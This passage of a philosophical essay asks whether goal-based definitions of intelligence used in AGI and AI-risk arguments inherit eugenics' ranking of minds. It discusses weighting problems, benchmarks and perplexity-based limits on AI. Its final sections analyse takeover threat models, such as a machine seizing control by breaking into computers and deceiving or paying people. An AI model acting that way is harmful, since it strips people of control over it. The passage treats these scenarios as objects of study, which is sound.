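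Eugenics illustrates why we need the rule. Galton developed the idea of correlation while studying inheritance, and Pearson gave it the formula that students still learn. Researchers now use that formula widely, including in studies of racial discrimination, and few people would reject their results because of who invented it.

Calling the critics' argument a genetic fallacy does not fully answer it. Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, argues that the fallacy lies in relying on irrelevant facts about origins, and that some facts about origins are relevant. For example, a law in a democracy has authority because of how the legislature passed it, and Catholic bishops claim an authority handed down from the Apostles without a break. Anyone who showed that the vote never took place, or that the line was broken, would have a good argument against that authority. The question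 is when such facts bear on a concept like intelligence.

### When origins take away a reason

Learning where a belief came from can remove the reason for holding it. Suppose someone in the 1920s believed, because of Brigham's book on the Army tests, that Nordic immigrants were innately more intelligent than others. When Brigham disowned the book in 1930, that person lost their reason for believing this, though his retraction didn't prove the belief false.

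The objection to Microsoft's *Sparks* paper works the same way if the paper relied on the authority of the experts who signed Gottfredson's statement. If it had argued for the definition on its merits, the statement's purpose would have mattered much less.

Critics could argue more broadly that people who grow up in a society that ranks everyone by IQ will find it natural to think minds can be ranked, whether or not they can. Srinivasan calls such a way of forming beliefs "alethically indifferent", meaning that we have no independent reason to think it leads to true beliefs. But she doubts that this is enough to show that someone lacks knowledge.

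Her example is her own feminism. A critic says that she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education, and would have believed the opposite with a different one. She answers that she reflected on women's experiences, which is a better method than believing what one is taught. The critic replies that she can call it better only by assuming that feminism is true. Neither can describe how she reached her beliefs without taking a side on whether they are right. An AI researcher could similarly answer that he believes in general ability because he has seen systems carry a skill from one task to another, and the argument would stall at the same point.

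The sweeping version also counts against the critics of AGI who use it, since their upbringing shaped their beliefs too. In an earlier paper, *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan points out that we hold all our beliefs because of accidents such as when and where we were born, so an accidental origin can't be enough to discredit one. She still thinks the challenge has some force. Anyone who keeps a belief in the face of it must suppose they were lucky in their upbringing, and powerful groups have often used that supposition to justify ruling over the "unlucky".

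### When origins reveal a function

A concept's history can't show that it is false, because concepts are neither true nor false. But a concept can be a good or bad tool, and its history may show what purpose people keep it for. Srinivasan finds this kind of genealogy in Nietzsche and Foucault, who cared less about whether our ideas are accurate than about their effects and whose power they support.

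Srinivasan gives a modern example from the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights took off in the 1970s partly because it helped to justify Western intervention in former colonies. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to change the world. Srinivasan thinks this misses Moyn's point, which is that the vocabulary spread because powerful people found it useful. That can be true even if the idea of a human right implies nothing about intervention. A defender of AGI who says that the definition doesn't mention anyone's worth is arguing as Tasioulas did, and a critic could respond as Srinivasan does.

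Cave tells this kind of history about intelligence. For most of two thousand years, he writes, Christian Europe valued piety above mental ability and based the right to rule on birth or divine will. Aristotle's argument that superior minds should govern became attractive again from the seventeenth century, when republicans needed an alternative to hereditary rule and colonisers needed a justification for conquest. Cave avoids the genetic fallacy, since he says this history does not discredit psychometrics as a whole and he doesn't ask anyone to give up the word "intelligence".

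But a concept may have lost the function it once had. Queloz takes this problem from Nicholas Smyth, who calls it "continuity failure". One theory explains morality by the needs of groups of 50 to 150 people, who had reason to treat each other well because they would soon meet again. Even if morality began that way, we can't infer from this what it does in a city of millions. Likewise, American officials once used the label "feebleminded" to decide whom to sterilise, but they no longer do. A critic who says that AGI carries on the function of IQ has to show which of the old conditions still hold.

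Intelligence testing of people still has some continuity with its origins. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that for much of the twentieth century, Britain used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic kinds of secondary education. IQ has fallen out of favour for that purpose, but similar tests remain in use, such as the "cognitive ability test", whose results correlate highly with g. Queloz allows that continuity in one part of society may be enough for a concept's origin to bear on its use today.

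Continuity is much harder to find for the goal-based definitions. Schools could not sort children with Legg and Hutter's formula, because nobody can calculate it exactly. If the concept of AGI has a harmful function, it is probably a newer one. Gebru and Torres say that the pursuit of AGI lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity, which may be such a function. The evidence for that has to come from what companies do now, and its strength does not depend on Galton.

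A genealogy can also support a concept. Queloz discusses the philosopher Edward Craig, who explained the concept of knowledge with a simple model in which people need information and so need a way to recognise good informants. Every society has that need, which suggests why the concept is still worth having.

One could defend a goal-based concept of intelligence along the same lines, though this argument is a reconstruction, not a published position. Someone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means harm and whether he could carry it out. The second question requires an idea of competence that doesn't depend on whether the stranger's goals are good. People needed that idea long before IQ tests, and the argument about AI risk applies it to machines. This need justifies having the concept but not putting all minds on one scale, because it is enough to know what this particular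 stranger can do.

### Clean origins do not acquit a concept

Suppose a defender calls the critics' argument a genetic fallacy, and then adds that the goal-based definitions are innocent because they come from decision theory. The two replies conflict. This is also a reconstruction, since neither side seems to have set the conflict out in print:

1. If origins don't show whether a concept is acceptable, eugenic origins don't count against AGI.
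2. But then origins in decision theory don't count in its favour.
3. If origins do count, critics may appeal to them as well, and defenders have to answer for the definitions that came from mental testing.

A good origin guarantees very little about how something will later be used. Binet made his test to help struggling pupils, but Terman soon recommended a version of it as a way to curtail the reproduction of the "feeble-minded".

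A defender might cite more than decision theory's respectable ancestry, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a good reason to take expected utility seriously. That reason has nothing to do with origins, since the proof would be equally valid if Galton had written it. The theorem is also about consistent preferences, so it gives no reason to call success at achieving goals "intelligence".

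Queloz distinguishes histories that give a reason to keep using a concept, histories that give a reason to drop it, and histories that do neither. The descent from decision theory gives no reason either to keep or to drop the word "intelligence". Queloz adds that a history of the third kind is no cause for alarm, since we may use a concept without showing that it is better than every possible rival.

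Defending a concept by its origin also leaves the defense vulnerable to any exception in the concept's history. The ten psychologists' definitions that Legg and Hutter started from are a problem for someone who argues that universal intelligence is acceptable because psychology had no part in it, but not for someone who defends it by what it measures.

A definition's lineage can still be used to answer a claim about history. Bender and Hanna make such a claim when they write that talk of intelligence is "race science all the way down", and it is no fallacy to correct a false statement about origins with a true one. The citations show that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's definitions don't descend from race science, but they don't show this for definitions built on mental tests. They also don't answer a critic who says that the word "intelligence" props up a hierarchy today, or that any single ranking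 of minds is objectionable.

### Two meanings of "value-neutral"

A defender who gives up the argument from descent can point to the content of the definitions and call them value-neutral. This could mean that the definitions don't specify which goals are good, or that nobody made a value judgement in constructing them.

The goal-based definitions mostly leave open what the goals are. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand on Boracay can be, by his definition, as intelligent as one that cures diseases.

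Defining intelligence as goal achievement still involves value judgements. Bostrom had to decide whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on Tuesdays could count as highly intelligent. Many people would consider wanting sensible things part of intelligence, but Bostrom left it out. Yudkowsky decided that wasting resources makes an agent less intelligent, and Legg and Hutter had to choose how much weight to give each environment. These may all be good decisions, but people with other purposes could have made them differently.

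Applying a definition can be neutral even when choosing it was not. When a government sets a poverty line, it has to judge what people need for a decent life. Once the line is set, checking whether a household's income falls below it takes only arithmetic.

### Is intelligence a thick concept?

Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes and evaluates at once. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of "open-minded", which describes how someone tends to form beliefs and also praises them for it. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on IQ research, they argue that intelligence is thick as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

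1. "Intelligent", in the sense that comes in degrees, is a term of praise as well as a description.
2. People have many abilities, and which of them we count as intelligence depends on what we value. That is why cultures disagree about it, and why experts within a single culture do too.
3. So anyone who defines or measures intelligence makes a value judgement, whether they notice it or not.

*Unsocial Intelligence*, which the same two authors wrote with Andrew Smart, extends the argument to AGI. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks matter and what counts as doing them well. Even Morris and colleagues, who set out to provide a common language for comparing systems, make such choices. They reject definitions based only on economic value because people value other things too, and they leave out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test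 that requires physical skill, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. Choosing between these approaches means deciding how much physical work matters. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors don't regard such choices as a flaw, but they want researchers to make them openly and give more people a say.

The natural reply is that "intelligence" can be a technical term, as "work" is in physics. To a physicist, someone who stands still holding a heavy box does no work on it, but nobody takes this to mean that the person is lazy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat "intelligence" in much the same way when they say that words are just words.

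Psychologists have also tried to define intelligence without value judgments. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". More recently, Warne and Burningham proposed that researchers avoid cultural disagreements by studying g, whose boundaries are set statistically. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that researchers still rely on values when they judge whether a measure is good. A common way to validate an intelligence test is to check whether its scores predict later success, and someone has to decide which kinds of success matter enough to predict.

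The two sides are partly talking about different things. In *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, Lewens (2025) points out that Anderson's idea of a thick concept differs from the one in moral philosophy, where "cruel" is thick because condemnation is part of its meaning. Anderson's argument needs only the weaker claim that values guide how we define a term, and the resulting term may be purely descriptive, like the poverty line. So the argument shows that value judgements went into the goal-based definitions, which their authors could admit without embarrassment, but not that a high score on one of them is a form of praise.

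An author who defines a term can't control what readers associate with it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* suggests that the everyday word "intelligent" keeps its favorable associations even when people apply it to machines. In its experiments, participants who were led to see an AI as highly intelligent also expected it to be more moral. This is awkward for people who warn about AI risk, because the second step of their argument is that capability does not bring good goals, and calling the machines "intelligent" encourages readers to assume that it does.

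In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian discuss wellbeing, another thick concept. They accept that researchers can turn such a concept into a technical term, but argue that when public policy is at stake, the responsible course is to settle the value judgement through a legitimate political process. By that standard, researchers can stipulate their own definition of intelligence for a paper about hypothetical agents, but that would not be enough to justify using the same definition in a law.

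### Koopman on "amoral AI"

Defenders tend to treat the absence of morals from their definitions of intelligence as a sign that the charge of eugenics is wrong. The history in *Artificing intelligence* (Koopman, 2025) suggests that AI shares this absence with IQ.

Koopman thinks AI's claim to intelligence is sound, though many critics try to disprove it, and instead questions the assumption that intelligence on its own can help to solve ethical and political problems rather than make them worse. People commonly find it contradictory that AI systems pass validated tests of intelligence and also produce biased and discriminatory analyses. Koopman argues that the early psychometricians made this combination possible by designing their tests to keep intelligence separate from the measurement of moral traits. Terman and others spread these tests through education in the 1920s. The wide use of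 testing over the following decades created the conditions in which Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence, from 1950 onwards, could succeed, leading to what Koopman calls "today's amoral AI".

If this is right, a defender can't distinguish a goal-based definition from IQ by pointing out that the definition leaves out morals. This holds even without the history. The psychologist Ian Deary, whom Cave quotes, says that intelligence tests do not measure wisdom, altruism, or many other things we value.

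Terman's intelligence tests resemble the goal-based definitions in leaving out moral character, but he thought that nobody could be reliably good without intelligence. According to *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence and goodness, his 1925 study of more than 1,500 exceptionally bright children included tests of trustworthiness and "moral stability", on which the average nine-year-old in the study scored like a typical child of 14. He had to measure these traits separately from intelligence, because a test that counted trustworthiness as part of being bright couldn't show whether bright children were more trustworthy. But he believed that intelligence and goodness went together, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds that they can vary almost independently.

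The claim about causes is harder to prove. By 1950 millions of people had taken intelligence tests, so Turing's readers were plausibly used to the idea that a short test of behaviour could reveal a mind. But this shows only that testing could have influenced him or his readers. The bibliography of Turing's 1950 paper lists mostly mathematicians and logicians, and no psychologists. His imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, produces no score that could rank anyone within a population. Letters or early reviews that compared the game to an IQ test would be better evidence of influence.

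Little beyond the resemblance links the goal-based definitions to eugenics. Their documented sources don't include Turing's game, and the idea of an ability that serves good and bad ends alike is much older than mental testing. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the power to do whatever achieves one's chosen goal. He thought it praiseworthy if the goal is noble and villainous if it is not. Aristotle also held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, so this older source is open to moral objection too.

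Koopman may mean his history to begin a criticism without completing it, which is how Queloz describes his general view of genealogy. In 2013 Koopman himself accused the philosopher Bernard Williams of the genetic fallacy. On this reading, Koopman is asking why anyone expected intelligence without morals to help with moral problems, and people who worry about AI risk have good reason to ask the same thing. They would probably disagree with him about how intelligence and morals came to be separate. In Koopman's history testers separated them, but according to the orthogonality thesis the separation is a fact about possible minds, which would remain true however we defined "intelligence".

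## Whether the definitions rank minds on one scale

Most goal-based definitions put agents, people included, on one scale only after someone has chosen which tasks count and how much. A different choice can reverse the order. The argument that any single ranking of minds reproduces the old hierarchy assumes that a goal-based definition produces such a ranking by itself.

### Utilities have no common unit

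Expected utility theory assigns numbers to each agent's outcomes, but the zero and unit of those numbers are arbitrary, so we can't use them to tell which of two agents has done better. One could try to fix this with a rule that each agent's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam then scores 0.75 if he ends up in Bangkok. Suppose a company starts selling trips to the Moon. He can't afford one, but he would like it so much that Cardiff is only halfway between Amsterdam and the Moon. His score for Bangkok falls to 0.375, although he is no worse at arranging holidays. The rule also favours people who are easy to please, since someone who wants nothing more than a cup of tea will usually score 1.

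The theory does sort agents in one way, by whether their preferences are consistent. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky writes that a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A isn't optimizing anything as it goes round the cycle, and he calls this stupid unless the stages are valuable in themselves. A reader objected that people behave like this all the time, as when a man wants security, gets bored with it, looks for adventure, and then wants security again. Another reader replied that this needn't be inconsistent, because a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. Whoever is right about people, consistency is a poor basis for ranking minds, because a machine that only wants to count grains of sand could be more consistent than any human being.

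### Weights decide the order

To compare agents, one has to give them the same tasks and score the results in the same units, as Legg and Hutter do with rewards. One then has to add up the results. Suppose agents A and B face three environments:

| | First environment | Second | Third | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
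| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6375 |

A is more intelligent under the first set of weights, and B is under the second. A scores 0.6 higher than B in the first environment and 0.6 lower in each of the other two, so A ranks higher overall only if the first environment has more weight than the other two combined, and no fact about A or B determines whether it should.

Legg and Hutter's formula would assign the first set of weights if the environments had complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. But those complexities depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. A language in which the third environment had the shortest description and the first had the longest would reverse the weights.

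One could drop the weights and rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By that standard, neither A nor B ranks above the other. The result is a partial ordering, which Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for.

How many pairs of agents the ordering ranks depends on which environments are included. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if every computable environment is included, the ordering ranks no agent above any other. If a rival seems to rank above an agent, the two must act differently at some point. Some environment leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever to anyone who acts as the agent does, and nothing to anyone else. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't rank above the agent.

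In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They argue that a "universal goal" standing for all goals at once is absurd, because whatever an agent does to achieve some goals will damage others. An agent can act intelligently only once it has a particular goal, and so a particular point of view.

### How far universal intelligence depends on the machine

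The reference machine is the computer or language in which theorists measure program length. For some purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching from one to another changes the measured complexity of any string of digits by at most a fixed amount, however long the string. This does not by itself show that intelligence scores are equally stable.

Leike and Hutter showed that they are not, which is notable because Hutter helped to devise the formula. They work with a slightly different version of it, which covers more environments and gives later rewards less weight by an explicit rule. A reference machine supplies what they call a universal mixture, meaning a set of weights in which every environment counts for something. AIXI, the idealised agent from which Legg and Hutter derived their formula, uses such a mixture to choose its actions, and it gets the highest possible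 score if the examiner uses the same one. The theorems are about what happens when the mixtures differ. In each of the first three, ε stands for any number above zero, however small:

- For any mixture that an examiner uses, there is another mixture such that an AIXI built on it scores less than ε above the lowest score any agent can get.
- For any AIXI, there is a mixture on which it scores ε or less, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
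- For any agent that a computer program could implement, there is a mixture on which it scores within ε of the highest possible score. One such agent is a program that does nothing.
- If rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps, there is a mixture on which all agents get the same score, which is also the highest possible.

The proof of the second theorem uses an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. It assigns this environment a weight of 0.99 and shares the remaining 0.01 among all the environments according to the old mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that opens with a different move scores at least 0.99.

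The first and third theorems use what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which gives great weight to an environment where any departure from a chosen routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI agent with this prior keeps to the routine as long as it expects some reward from it, so it never finds out that departing doesn't have this result.

These theorems prove that bad machines exist, but not that anyone would choose one. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could also require a machine that translates easily to and from a familiar one, but then someone has to choose the familiar one. A bad machine also doesn't have to be very different from an ordinary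 one. By Leike and Hutter's bound, a machine with a dogmatic prior set at ε = 0.01 can run the ordinary machine's programs with only 7 extra bits, though translating in the other direction may take many more.

Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to cause less trouble in practice, because they thought a very powerful agent would score well on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. They wrote that the choice is important for more limited agents. Every human being is a limited agent in this sense. A machine based on a language for handling lists would favour agents good with list-like structures, and one based on a logic language would favour agents good with rules. A very simple machine would give more weight to small abstract problems, like the number series and logic puzzles in some IQ tests.

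Legg and Veness chose a very simple machine, a language with eight symbols, largely because more realistic ones are hard to build. They named the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient because people know IQ as a measure of intelligence. A formula with no psychometric content can still favour the sort of puzzle that psychologists use, because short programs generate such puzzles. People who are good at them would benefit even though nobody copied Terman.

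The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raised the problem of weights in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of a 2026 Nature article arguing that current AI systems are already generally intelligent. Easwaran pointed out that Legg and Hutter's ideal agent does best only on average, over problems drawn from one particular probability distribution. He finds it implausible that anything could be a universal intelligence unless some distribution is objectively correct. He still thinks that humans are more general than thermostats and calculators, and probably than most bacteria and plants. But he considers many animals, corporations, Wikipedia and some neural networks too different from us to be called more or less general.

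Easwaran's view is more plausible than either extreme. Almost any reasonable weighting of the tasks people are likely to care about will put a human above a thermostat. The weights matter most when two agents are similar in ability or good at different things, as two people usually are. Eugenicists wanted to make fine distinctions between people, which is where a ranking by universal intelligence would depend most on the examiner's choices. Critics can fairly reply that IQ tests also depended on their designers' choices, and that the scores were still used to decide what happened to people.

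### Optimization power and money

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't require a common set of tasks, because it judges each agent by its own preferences, but it still depends on how we count outcomes. An agent that opens a door by finding the one right setting of ten switches has exerted 10 bits of optimization power if we count the settings, but only 1 bit if we count two outcomes, door open and door shut. Both descriptions are correct. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* added that real-world outcomes usually don't come in separate units, so one has to choose some way of measuring them other than simple counting.

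Agents also score higher on this measure when they own more. Suppose a town has 1,024 flats, and the better ones cost more. Two women rank the flats in the same order and are equally good at finding a home. One can afford any flat and takes the best, so she scores 10 bits. The other can afford only the cheapest 256 and takes the best of those. Since 769 flats are at least as good as hers, she scores about 0.4 bits. The richer woman scores about 24 times as high, although each got the best home she could afford.

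Yudkowsky corrects the score by dividing it by the resources used. Suppose the rich woman spent £1,000,000 and the poor one £100,000. The rich woman still scores more than twice as much per pound. If we count only the flats that each of them could afford, the poor woman's score rises to 8 bits, which is eight times as much per pound as the rich woman's. The two are equally skilled and should tie, but each method puts a different woman ahead.

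Yudkowsky saw that dividing optimization by the resources used was a crude measure even for computers. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second was probably better designed. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so the second mind hits a target about a trillion times smaller with twice the computing.

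Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to the division, suggested using a production function, which describes how output depends on each input, to ask how much output rises when one input increases. Yudkowsky answered that this also divides output by resources, and that one would still need to know what the inputs and outputs are worth. He argued that the memories a writer draws on for an essay are harder to price than computing time. Using market prices, he added, only leaves the valuation to investors, so it is no better than their judgment.

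He was left comparing agents with the same resources. Human engineers, he argued, are more intelligent than natural selection because they would produce far better designs if they too had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. That is a sensible way to compare two designs for a computer program, since one can run both on the same hardware, but it is much harder to give two people the same upbringing, friends and money.

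A reader of *Optimization* took this further, arguing that two people with the same genes, one born in the early 1900s and one today, could achieve very different things because of what other people had discovered in between. He thought he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization processes rather than optimizers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

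That reply suits the argument about AI risk, which concerns what a machine could do with whatever resources it has. But it makes optimization power useless for Terman's purpose, which was to find out how much ability each person was born with, because a rich person could score higher than an equally talented poor one.

### Strange intelligence

One can accept a goal-based definition and still reject a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and cite Legg and Hutter for a related definition. But they argue that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that any way of sorting and weighting them is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give it a very different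 number.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that humans seem general mainly because we judge by human tasks. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They call minds that work like ours "familiar" and other minds "strange". A strange intelligence may be far better than people at some things and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake proves that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that we lack it. A high IQ score doesn't prove that a machine has general intelligence either, because at best such scores correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans.

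Recent results fit this description. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. That model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment, but 100 per cent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from the test's makers in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Claude therefore did better on the standard set-up, but comparing only the best score for each model would put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead.

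Models differ even more in how often they guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly, a rate measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59 per cent of the time at its maximum effort setting. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave rates of 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its Gemini 4 Argon. A physicist who can check every step may not mind the guessing, but a nurse looking up a dose would. The firm also combines test results into a single score, its Intelligence Index. The score gives customers a quick comparison, but the ranking depends on which tests the firm includes and how much each counts.

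Some models can still be ranked even though their abilities are uneven. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on an older test, *ARC-AGI-2*, in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to figures from the test makers quoted by Mowshowitz. When one model scores that much higher than another and does at least as well on nearly everything else, it will rank higher under any sensible weighting of abilities.

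Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is also weaker for comparisons among people than for comparisons between people and machines. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Human scores on mental tests tend to correlate, which is why psychologists calculate g. Changing the weights on the tests would often reverse the order of two people with similar scores, but would seldom do so if their scores were very different. Adding tasks that the tests leave out, such as comforting a child or repairing an engine, could change the order more. So a defender shouldn't rely on this argument alone to show that people can't be ranked.

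### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Much can depend on a scale that has nothing to do with IQ, as an exchange between two AI companies in late 2026 shows. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

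Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens that actually came next. The surprisal of those tokens, in bits, is 1, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2. The perplexity is therefore 2² = 4, the same as if the model had given equal probabilities to four possible tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers at IBM introduced the measure in the 1970s to describe how hard a speech recognition task was. It uses the same logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend for predictions, so it covers the predicting half of their definition but not the steering half.

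On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, most of which they apply after the model has learned to predict text. This training can make the model much better at carrying out tasks without improving the prediction score, so a company near the limit would have a reason to do more of it.

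Kaplan's objection is an example of the problem with weights. A limit based on perplexity gives all the weight to prediction. Someone also has to choose the text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI used its own code as the text for tracking its models' progress. A model that had learned mostly from novels could do worse on that text without being less capable in general.

Perplexity is an especially odd scale for comparing machines with people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that was far worse than people at most other things. A perplexity limit could still be useful if it tracked how dangerous models are, but we would learn little from a model's distance from the human score.

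Perplexity can't be traced to Galton, and the proposal isn't about ranking people, but that doesn't make the choice of scale neutral. The choice would decide which companies have to stop and prove that their models are safe, and which abilities they could keep increasing in the meantime, so companies have an interest in which scale is used.

### What the risk argument needs

If no overall ranking of minds is objective, people who warn of machines "more intelligent than us" may seem to be in trouble. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) dealt with this problem in *The Singularity*. He first sets out the familiar argument that we will build machines as intelligent as we are, that these will lead to more intelligent ones, and that repeating the step will produce machines far beyond us. He then admits that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be measured. Many researchers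 accept g, he notes, but others don't, and what holds among humans may not hold for machines. So he restates the argument without the word. It now needs three assumptions:

1. There is some capacity, G, that amplifies itself. A system with more of it is correspondingly better at creating systems with still more of it.
2. We can create systems that have more of G than we do.
3. Some other capacity that we care about, H, rises when G rises far enough.

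If all three are true and nothing intervenes, G will grow rapidly and H will grow with it. Chalmers's G, unlike Spearman's g, can be any capacity that meets the conditions. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning. One can test programming directly by checking whether the programs work, and use the result without deciding how programming compares with poetry.

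Chalmers's version is about how capacities grow. The last step of the risk argument, that very capable machines could disempower or kill us, depends on H being a capacity that brings power, such as skill at breaking into computers, designing weapons, making money or persuading people. The machines wouldn't have to be better than us at everything.

But the danger depends on which abilities a machine has. Stockfish is better at chess than any human, and this gives it no power. A machine that could break into any computer would still depend on people to supply electricity and replace its chips, and they might notice what it was doing. One superior ability is enough for a catastrophe only if it is destructive enough by itself, as with the smallpox virus, which killed hundreds of millions of people without any ability to plan. To take control and keep it, a machine would need a combination of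 abilities that left its opponents no easy way to stop it, although it could make up for some weaknesses by paying or deceiving people who didn't share them.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* suggests that writers on AI risk exaggerate how far clever planning leads to power, because they think of games such as Go and Diplomacy, which reward it, rather than the authority and trust that get people to work together. This is a good objection to anyone who infers power directly from a high score on strategic reasoning. It is weaker against the risk argument as a whole, since a machine might be able to gain trust, and people can give machines authority without being outwitted. But anyone making that argument still has to explain how a machine would get people's cooperation or manage without it.

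Some versions of the argument rely on a stronger assumption. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't need weights either, because an agent that is ahead in every domain is ahead under any weighting. But someone still has to choose the domains of interest, and the machine it describes may never exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain worse than people at some things. They also report the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect superintelligence to be preceded by a machine that behaves just like a human may miss the approach of something more uneven but still very powerful.

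A machine could be dangerous if it surpassed people in only a few abilities, provided they were the right ones and it could use them against people trying to stop it. The risk argument therefore doesn't need an overall scale of minds, but it is harder to make without one. Someone who predicts "superintelligence" in ten years has to say which abilities they mean, what evidence there is that each will improve, and how a machine with those abilities would get past its remaining weaknesses.

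## From ranking abilities to ranking persons

Even if a ranking of minds survived every objection about weights, it would take further premises to turn it into a hierarchy of persons. Eugenicists added such premises, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould listed several of their steps in a passage that Cave quotes. Psychologists treated intelligence as a single thing, located it in the brain, gave each person one number for it, and then used the numbers "to rank people in a single series of worthiness". With heredity and reproduction added, the reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises.

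1. Scale: we can place people on one scale of mental ability.
2. Inheritance: a person's place on the scale is a fact about that person, and largely inherited.
3. Worth: people higher on the scale are worth more, or have more right to rule.
4. Control: society may therefore encourage people near the top to have children and prevent people near the bottom from doing so.

### The premises compared with the AI risk argument

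The risk argument does not need the first premise, that there is a single scale. Many people who make the argument still talk as though there were one, so they often share this premise with the eugenicists.

Eugenicists needed the second premise because, if poor schooling caused low scores, the remedy would be better schools, not sterilisation. The risk argument does not depend on whether a machine's abilities come from its design, its training, its tools or a thousand copies of itself working together. It does assume that ability carries over from one situation to another, since a machine that did well only in laboratory tests would threaten nobody. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that calling a system intelligent is a judgement about how it copes with a particular situation, and that intelligence is not a property of the system. The risk argument is compatible with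 this view if it is restricted to predictions about dangerous situations, such as a machine having access to a bank's computers.

Bostrom's 2014 discussion of embryo selection assumes that human intelligence is partly heritable. But embryo selection is a different way of producing greater intelligence from building machines, and removing that discussion would not affect what he says about machines.

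The two arguments conflict over the third premise. If greater intelligence brought a right to rule, a takeover by machines would be legitimate. Klotz distinguishes the survival value of intelligence, its usefulness as a means to various ends, and its moral value. The risk argument requires only that intelligence be useful to whoever has it. Klotz doubts that intelligence helps a species survive, since horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* without much of it.

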